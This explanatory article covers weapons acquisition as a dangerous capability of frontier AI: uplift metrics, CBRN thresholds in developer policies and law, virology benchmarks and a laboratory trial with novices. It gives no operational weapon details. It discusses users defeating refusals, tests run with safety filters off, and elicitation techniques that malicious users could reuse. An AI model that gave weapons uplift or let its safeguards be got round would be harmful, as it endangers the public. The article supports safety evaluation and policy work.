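# Weapons acquisition as a dangerous capability of frontier AI models

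## What the 2023 definition says

In AI safety, weapons acquisition is an AI model's ability to get hold of existing weapons, help build weapons, or make discoveries that lead to new kinds of weapon. It is one of nine "dangerous capabilities" that a group of researchers listed in 2023 for developers to test for in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. A capability is dangerous if it could contribute to extreme harm, whether or not the model is inclined to use it. Testers have since focused more narrowly on how much models help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

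The list appeared in May 2023 in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities, and policy and safety groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center, so staff of three competing developers endorsed the same vocabulary. The paper objected that existing tests checked for problems such as bias, toxicity and untruthfulness, and that very few were designed to detect harm on the largest scale.

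Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme risk" to mean tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states. Helping someone buy a handgun would count as weapons acquisition in the everyday sense, but it would fall far below that threshold. They added in a footnote that harm on this scale is hard to cause, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups that try to cause it often fail.

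They divide testing into dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which measure what it is inclined to do. Weapons acquisition is a capability, but whether a model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities is a matter of inclination. A model that refuses every request about weapons may therefore still have the full capability, and anyone who gets around the refusals can use it. For this reason, it matters whether testers ran a model with its safeguards on or off. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, note that results from safeguarded models alone can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once users learn to defeat the safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still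 treats capabilities and propensities as separate things to measure, with propensities bearing on how likely the harm is.

### The entry on weapons acquisition

Under the 2023 definition, a model has this capability if it can "gain access to existing weapons systems" or "contribute to building new weapons". It also has the capability if it can make, or significantly assist with, "scientific discoveries that unlock novel weapons".

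A "new" weapon here most naturally means a newly made one, possibly of a kind that states developed decades ago, while a "novel" weapon needs new scientific work to design. If the two words meant the same thing, the sentence on discoveries would mostly repeat the one before it. Much of the later testing depends on this difference between known and novel weapons.

Access is the least developed part of the entry. The entry gives no example of it, but in the ordinary sense of the word it could include buying a weapon, stealing one or gaining control of someone else's. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a blog post that accompanied the paper, shortened the whole entry to the ability to "design or acquire weapons", with biological and chemical weapons as examples. The closest thing to an existing test that the paper cites is OpenAI's pre-release check of whether GPT-4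 could buy certain chemical compounds.

The definition's example of building a weapon is a model that might put together a biological weapon with people helping it, or give someone instructions good enough to make one. The model runs the project with human help in the first case and advises a person who runs it in the second. Both count under the definition, but they need different tests. Evaluators can give a model that acts a task and watch what it does. The value of instructions depends on who follows them, so a good test of them needs human participants.

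The entry does not specify how much the model has to contribute, whom it is helping, or what that person could have done without it. Read literally, the phrase "contribute to building new weapons" would also cover the help that a chemistry textbook provides.

Shevlane and colleagues qualify this in two ways. They expect the riskiest cases to involve several dangerous capabilities together, and they leave it to further research to find out which combinations are worst. Some capabilities on their list are obvious ones to combine with weapons acquisition, including long-horizon planning, which is the ability to carry a project with many dependent steps through setbacks. The researchers also point out that a model need not have every ability a harmful project requires, because the user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply some. A malicious user, a badly aligned model, or both must still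 turn those abilities to harm.

The resulting rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". Under this assumption, the assessment does not depend on intentions, so a developer cannot dismiss a worrying result by pointing out that most customers are harmless. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model behaves as intended.

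The rule is hard to apply when people can supply what a model lacks, because whether the model's capabilities are "sufficient" then depends on who those people are. A model that is no use to a beginner may provide the one thing a trained team still needs. The rule does not specify which people to assume, and later work has mostly handled this by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

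### CBRN, uplift and baseline

CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, gives working definitions. Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals that harm by reacting with the body. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that come from them, to cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological weapons harm through ionising radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy by fission or fusion. The 2023 entry is broader than these four kinds because it does not exclude conventional arms. CBRN weapons also do not always cause extreme harm. The study's attack scenarios start at 100 casualties, so a scenario can qualify and still fall short of the 2023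 threshold by a factor of a hundred or more.

Uplift is how much more likely a person or team is to succeed at a task with the model than without it. The baseline is whatever the person is assumed to have without the model, such as an internet connection. As a difference:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

As a ratio:

relative uplift = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success with the baseline)

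The two can rank the same results in opposite orders. In a report for the research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how a hypothetical future AI system might change three groups' chances of succeeding at the laboratory part of making a biological weapon. All three groups have enough money to try. The last three columns below are derived from these estimates by simple arithmetic.

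| Group | People worldwide | Success without the AI | Success with it | Difference | Ratio | Extra people able to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | 30,000 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 10 points | 11 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 1.8 million |

The PhDs gain the most when the gain is measured as a difference and the least when it is measured as a ratio. "Twice as likely" or "eleven times as likely" means little without the starting probability. Ratios are especially unstable when the baseline is near zero, because one or two extra successes in a small trial can make the ratio several times larger.

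The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of formula. Gupta and colleagues compare the model with public tools alone, meaning ordinary internet search. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection gave Beam to ten participants and Kimi K3 to ten others to test whether Beam helped novices more with a written plan, though the report acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance. The company wanted to know what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. That is a fair question for a release decision, but comparing each model only with existing models can obscure a large cumulative increase. If five successive models each add three percentage points over the one before, the fifth is fifteen points above the first model's baseline.

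"Success" also needs a definition, because studies measure it differently. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants write plans but do not carry them out. Experts score the plans without knowing which participants had access to the model, partly by estimating the probability that each step would work. Other studies use written questions or real laboratory work with harmless materials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against comparing uplift figures across such different designs. This advice is sound, since writing a better plan is not the same achievement as getting a better result in the laboratory.

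### From uplift to risk

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not give the risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates from four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × damage per success

Uplift changes the third factor. If the other three stay fixed, the added harm equals the increase in success probability multiplied by those three, so the same ten-point increase can add very little harm or a great deal, depending on who gets it. The table shows part of this. PhDs have twice the uplift of the graduates, measured as a difference, but there are so many more graduates that their smaller gain produces over sixty times as many newly capable people. Almost none of those people would ever want to try, and willingness to try is a further factor that no test of a model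 can measure.

States, by contrast, are few and already skilled, so a model may improve their chances only a little in relative terms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a modest improvement could still matter more for states, because they can combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced facilities.

Righetti did the calculation for one scenario, an epidemic caused by an individual or a group of up to five people. The model multiplies the number of potential actors by their chance of success in the laboratory, their chance of overcoming the practical obstacles outside it, the share who would want to try, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. If AI raised graduates' laboratory success rate by ten percentage points and also helped with operational planning, then without further safeguards the estimated yearly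 probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many years, most with no attack and a rare one with an enormous toll.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range without the AI runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, which extends above the central estimate with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates, 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. Righetti also rates the available evidence as low for three of the six factors: laboratory success, the share of people who would try, and the chance of an epidemic. Trials with human participants can improve the estimate for laboratory success but do little for the other two.

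The factors don't stay fixed in practice either. People who would otherwise have judged the project hopeless might try it if they had a capable model, and Righetti's scenario accounts for this by doubling the share of graduates who would try. Murray and colleagues make the related criticism that the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the resulting risk.

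### Why much of the evidence appears only in summary

Shevlane and colleagues warn that testing for dangerous capabilities could spread them. A published result may show that a new offensive technology is feasible and so encourage others to invest in it. The paper cites the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A test dataset is dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and harmful ends, because somebody else could train a model on it. The techniques that testers use to draw out a model's full ability, such as special prompts or additional training, may also work for malicious users of similar models. A model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous to study it is itself a hazard, and the paper compares the more inventive work of this kind to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give viruses new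 abilities.

A second reason to keep test questions private is that, once online, they can end up in the training data of later models. Those models' scores, good or bad, are then weak evidence of their real ability or safety.

Researchers mostly publish aggregate results and withhold operational details. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of beginners using language models, does this, and argues in its impact statement that hiding such evidence would hold back governance and access controls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons risk unintentionally breaching national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often use harmless stand-in tasks instead, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Data on how states use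 AI is frequently classified, so there is the least public evidence about the actors with the most resources.

Secrecy of this sort can also hide ordinary under-reporting. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement alongside the results. Much of the information they found missing was not sensitive. Developers often left out basic facts about method, such as the number of questions in a test, how graders marked the answers, or the exact version of the model, and it is hard to see how these would help a malicious reader. According to Gupta and colleagues, none of the published model reports checked against McCaslin and colleagues' standard met it.

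## Disputes over what should count

The 2023 entry covers any weapon, any user and any amount of help. Developers need something narrower to decide whether to release a model, so they have written capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. Lawmakers have written their own definitions. These texts differ on which weapons count, whom the model must help and how much, and what that help should be compared with. Some critics also object that nearly all of them concern large general-purpose models.

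### Which weapons?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on severe risks from its models. The first version, from December 2023, put all CBRN weapons in one category. The April 2025 version kept thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. To qualify for a threshold under that version, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo.

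Anthropic made the same cut ten months later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for all CBRN weapons. The company justified the lower one by the number of extra people who could do such damage and the lack of a clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, keeps the narrower scope, and neither its text nor its changelog explains why the company removed radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy is meant to cover only the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, and a separate usage policy covers other misuse.

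The best argument for the cut is the scale of harm. A contagious pathogen can kill people far from its release site, so a small group could in principle cause a very large disaster. A nuclear weapon could kill as many, but it needs fissile material, which states guard and a chatbot cannot supply. A radiological device would be unlikely to kill thousands. If the aim is to prevent harm on the 2023 scale, biological weapons should be the first priority. The argument is weaker for chemical weapons, which also do not spread from person to person.

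Gupta and colleagues tested all four kinds of weapon and found "material uplift" only for radiological ones, which both companies had removed from their thresholds. The study's scenarios started at 100 casualties, so supporters of the removal can argue that the harm is too small for a policy about catastrophe. That is a fair reason to reserve the most expensive safeguards for biology, but not to stop measuring radiological uplift. The study's results led the developer to add safeguards against radiological misuse, and when retested, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

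Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy addresses conventional weapons in one place, a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The fields of concern it lists are weapons development, energy, robotics and AI. For now, the company tests only for AI research, arguing that this field suits current models, is easier to assess, and could speed up progress in all the others. This reasoning holds if AI research is the first field to accelerate, but a model that sped up missile design and not AI research would not trigger the threshold.

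*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) objects to the whole focus on CBRN weapons. It calls the CBRN risk hypothetical and says that attention to it has crowded out military uses of AI that already endanger civilians: intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Its main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, targeting systems used in Gaza. It says these systems relied on fallible personal data and contributed to a large civilian death toll. Because commercial models also learn from personal data, the paper argues, an adversary could use them for surveillance and targeting, and limits on computing power or on publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) would not prevent this. It suggests removing personal data from training sets and keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

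Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the three systems in Gaza are not general-purpose models of the kind the 2023 paper was about. Their evidence about general-purpose models consisted mostly of proposals and contractors' advertising, which show an intention to use the models for targeting but not how much they help. Still, the scale argument does not fully answer the objection, because wars kill tens of thousands of people and the 2023 definition of extreme risk explicitly includes the outbreak of war. The two cases differ more in who does the harm than in its scale. CBRN thresholds are meant to keep a dangerous ability from people who lack it, whereas targeting systems serve armed forces that already have weapons. Refusals and user checks are of little use when the military is the customer. The objection therefore supports rules on military procurement and use more than it supports another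 entry in a company's threshold table.

### Whose ability, and how much help?

Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A model meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons must be known ones, which Anthropic calls "non-novel", and have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

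CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model meets it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. With the model, a well-resourced team could carry the work from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Four footnotes in Anthropic's policy make this more exact:

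- The weapons must be able to cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.
- A well-resourced team is, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The "small number" of specialists is, for example, in the hundreds.

This wording dates from May 2026. Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, create or obtain weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) said in its update log that the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which summarizes part of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, the company regards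 the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

A model could nevertheless meet one version and not the other. The new version has a lower threshold for harm, since a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 now qualifies, but it requires more help from the model, which must be able to replace a world-leading specialist rather than just help significantly. A model that saved an expert team months of work on a novel weapon, but could not substitute for the specialist they lacked, might have met the February wording but would not meet the current one.

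Read literally, the two thresholds also leave out a model that would greatly help trained biologists make a known weapon but be little use to a beginner. The 2025 policy partly covered this case, because its higher threshold included "substantially accelerating existing processes" in state programmes. The omission matters because laboratory PhDs gained the most in percentage points in Righetti's estimates.

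OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical, make a similar distinction. Under the 2025 framework, a model is High if it gives novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The second case resembles the 2023 paper's example of a model that assembles a weapon itself. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. The 2025 framework has no separate threshold for help with novel threats that are not highly dangerous.

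Two legal texts cover more than either company's policy. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk partly through "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing any CBRN weapon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increase the impact they can achieve, in the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of CBRN weapons and materials. The word "acquisition" includes access to existing weapons, as the 2023 paper did. Anthropic's policy includes such access only through the word "obtain" in CB-1.

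| Definition | Who gets the help | Weapons | Size of harm | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known chemical or biological | Serious potential for catastrophe | None |
| CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological | COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High (2025) | Novices with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools of 2021 |
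| OpenAI Critical (2025) | Experts, or nobody if the model does the work | Novel threats, or regulated biological ones | Same as High | None |
| SB 53 | Anyone | CBRN | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Public sources other than foundation models |
| EU code | Malicious actors | CBRN | No figure | None |

SB 53's bar for harm is far below the tens of thousands of deaths in the 2023 paper. Its test of help also differs, because "expert-level" describes the quality of the assistance rather than the difference it makes. A model could give expert-level help that users did not need or could not use. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts judged between 19% and 69% of the sampled conversations to be at expert level, depending on the kind of weapon, yet three of the four kinds showed no material uplift.

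The companies' wording also matters legally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words with no measurable meaning, such as "severe". "Significantly help" in CB-1 has the same weakness. Anthropic replies that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic may be right, but a company that hasn't defined "significantly" before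 testing can choose a definition afterwards that suits the result.

### Compared with what?

CB-2 concerns what a team could do with a new model that it could not have done with the best AI of 2023. Reflection instead compared Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with similar open-weight models. It rated Beam's biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that, relative to those models, Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand existing threats.

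The following numbers are invented to show the difference. Suppose a group of people has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task with the internet alone, a 12% chance with an open-weight model that is already available, and a 13% chance with a new model.

- Against the internet, the new model's uplift is 13 − 5 = 8 percentage points.
- Against the open-weight model, it is 13 − 12 = 1 percentage point.

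Both figures are correct. The first measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world, which a health ministry or a legislature needs to know when it plans defences. It includes the effect of earlier releases. Seven of the eight points came from the open-weight model, an increase its developer could not have called marginal. The second figure measures what the developer of the new model would change by releasing it or holding it back. Withholding it would lower the group's chance of success by only one point, because nobody can recall the copies of the open-weight model.

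A baseline fixed at 2023 will become less useful over time, because more and more models will exceed the threshold and it will no longer help anyone choose between them. A moving baseline avoids this problem, but it hides cumulative increases in risk, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk against competitors could weaken their standards together. Anthropic tries to use both. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that its models add to the risk from other developers, and also the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

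Beam's results show how much a rating can depend on the choice of baseline. Reflection compared 13 open-weight models on a test of practical knowledge about work with dangerous human pathogens. Beam came first with 61%, one point ahead of Kimi K3. All 13 scored at least 48%, and 31% was enough to beat the median expert. On a comparative baseline, Beam added almost nothing to what was already available, which supports a rating of "Limited". Against the internet or the AI of 2023, the same scores would call for further testing, since knowledge questions alone cannot show what a user would achieve.

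The company's 20-person planning trial is similarly ambiguous. Nine of the ten novices with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group without AI, but so many zeros suggest that the typical novice gained little. The score of 56 is harder to dismiss because attacks are rare, and the danger may come from the unusual user who succeeds. Ten people per group are too few to show how common such users are.

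Gupta and colleagues propose fixing all these choices before a study begins. Under their threshold-exceedance framework, researchers first define who may take part, including a minimum and maximum level of training, and then define the attack scenarios and the rule for deciding whether uplift is material. In their study, they divided 527 participants into three groups: one planned with the internet, one with the model, and one with the internet before revising the plan with the model. Uplift counts as material if at least one measure of plan quality improves by 10% or more of its range and the improvement is statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures. This must hold both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Further criteria cover the quality of the model's instructions and whether the plans look more likely to succeed than past real-world attempts.

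Fixing the rule in advance prevents a developer from choosing the interpretation after seeing the results, but the rule can still be wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the eight-point uplift in the invented example would not count as material, yet Righetti's scenario assumed a gain of only ten points for graduates, and the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic rose severalfold. A small study is more likely to miss a 10% uplift, so "no material uplift" does not mean no uplift. The framework also leaves part of the baseline dispute open, because the comparison group had only a search engine, while the public tools of 2026 include capable open-weight models.

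### Which systems?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) question the focus on large language models. (This is Ritwik Gupta of Berkeley, not Rahul Gupta of Amazon, who led the threshold study.) They argue that US policy has treated the computing power used to train a model as a measure of its danger. A 2023 executive order, for instance, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and export controls targeted the most powerful chips.

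Their counterexamples are systems that fall far below the limits on computing power. Ukraine's armed forces use modest hardware to run models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models have. Another system, trained on a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun, identifies radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers.

Gupta and Reddie define weaponisation by its effects. An AI system counts as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to materially facilitate either. It also counts if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do these things, whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not count. Independent evaluators would test what systems can do on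 specific dangerous tasks, and governments would update their export controls to match the results.

The examples show that a system can be militarily useful without being large. They do not show that size is irrelevant to CBRN weapons, where the worry about novices rests on broad knowledge and patient explanation, which are strengths of large general-purpose models. The paper also cites DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, which Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with export controls. Both are large language models, so they are evidence that the chip controls have gaps, not that small systems are the greater danger. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power is relevant but call it an unstable substitute for defining and testing the harm.

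Their definition is also very broad. "Asymmetric advantage" covers intelligence analysis and logistics optimisation, so much ordinary military software would qualify. The definition sets no minimum scale of harm and treats a country defending itself the same as a terrorist group. It could serve as a list of things to examine, but not as a threshold for restricting them.

Enforcement is harder still, because evaluators can test only a system that exists and that somebody gives them, and a small model on cheap hardware is the easiest kind to build without telling anyone. Regulators can estimate the computing power for a large training run before it starts, so computing power is a reasonable basis for deciding which models to test first, though a poor one for deciding which are dangerous. Gupta and Reddie come close to this position, proposing to keep limits on computing power but adjust them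 as test results come in.

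## Help with building known weapons

CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both concern people with modest training who want to make an existing type of weapon. The evidence on whether current models help them comes from tests of what the models know, trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model, and the developers' own overall judgements. The evidence so far conflicts. The best models score far above virologists on written questions about laboratory work, but in the one large trial in a real laboratory, beginners with AI models finished the work no more often than beginners with only the internet.

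### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about why laboratory work in virology has gone wrong and how to fix it. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model in the test's original study scored 43.8%. The 61% counts only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra answered. SecureBio tested a version with the biological safety filters switched off, so the score reflects the model's capability rather than the help available to ordinary customers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor on this test but lower on two others, in molecular biology and in highly specialised biological knowledge.

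A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much use to someone who needs the answers. A high score is harder to interpret. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, published an essay on this by Righetti, who co-authored the laboratory trial and whose risk estimates appear above. Righetti writes that developers could until recently point to models doing worse than experts to help rule out the danger, but that on most biology tests they no longer can. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined eight AI companies' biological testing and found that models had quickly reached the top of the published benchmarks, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that many test questions are no longer informative.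 The recent gains were concentrated in the difficult questions, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

The format of a test also affects what its results show. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that recalling the capital of Laos is harder than picking it from a list of four cities. Finding errors that a tester planted in a published protocol does not show that a model can help someone whose experiment has just failed.

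*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the field that mostly covers how far these measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. In an earlier essay, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Turner argues that what matters is what a person can do at the laboratory bench, including the small decisions that never appear in a paper's methods section. A test question is already written, contains the relevant facts and has an answer key, whereas a beginner has to realise that there is a question to ask, describe the problem properly, judge the answer and carry it out, at every step of a long project.

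### The laboratory trial

Trials with people come closer to measuring whether a model helps someone build a weapon. If researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, a large enough difference between the groups is good evidence that the model caused it, though only for those participants, models and tasks. Early trials tested only written plans. In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared attack plans written by 15 teams, some with language models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no statistically significant difference.

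In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology work in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

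The tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Three were "core" tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three. The task percentages below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

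| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

The AI group's success rate on the main measure was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

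The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, the AI group's advantage narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, with success rates of 80% for the AI group and 63% for the internet group. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. In that model, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for these AI models and users.

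The result partly reflects how people used the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. METR's essay warns that such trials may underestimate real-world help, because people outside a trial could have longer to learn and other developers could build tools on top of the models. In other ways, the trial may have made the work easier than it would be in reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project.

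### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to check whether the trial proved, as many readers believed, that biology depends on skills no chatbot can teach. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), concentrates on molecular cloning, the one task at which the AI group did slightly worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. These choices can be made on a computer, and a good model should be able to help with them.

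In the AI group 60 people requested materials, and the original study had coded 56 of them as choosing correctly. Since only 12 went on to succeed, 44 people appeared to have failed at the bench with the right materials in front of them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, with the correct ones somewhere among them, and had then used the wrong ones. They recoded everyone according to the last attempt in their notebooks:

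- 60 people requested materials.
- 33 of them used the right fragments.
- 29 of those also used a method that could have worked.
- 12 succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on step depends on which of these numbers goes underneath:

12 ÷ 56 = 21%

12 ÷ 29 = 41%

If the second figure is right, beginners with a workable plan were about twice as successful at the lab work as the original coding implied, and much of the failure happened before the lab work began.

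The second figure probably overstates what the others would have achieved, because the 29 were not a random sample. People who picked the right fragments despite poor advice from the models may also have been more careful or more able at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the rest would have failed anyway. Coding people by their last attempt may inflate the figure further. Everyone who succeeded is in the 29 by definition, but someone who tried the right combination, botched it, and then switched to a wrong one would count as having chosen badly, even though they first failed for lack of skill. If five people did that (an invented number), the rate would be 12 ÷ 34, or 35%.

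If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. That would be a large improvement on one task, but even on this generous estimate most of the group would have failed it, and the recount does not cover the other two core tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions much better. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. This is a reasonable expectation for cloning, where the advice was demonstrably wrong. But it still uses the behaviour of models to predict how people will perform. Predictions of that kind were wrong about the 2025 trial, in which subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete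 the core tasks.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, regardless of when models are released, and using them to check whether the quicker benchmarks are reliable.

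### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, written advice from an AI model will not help a beginner much, even as models improve.

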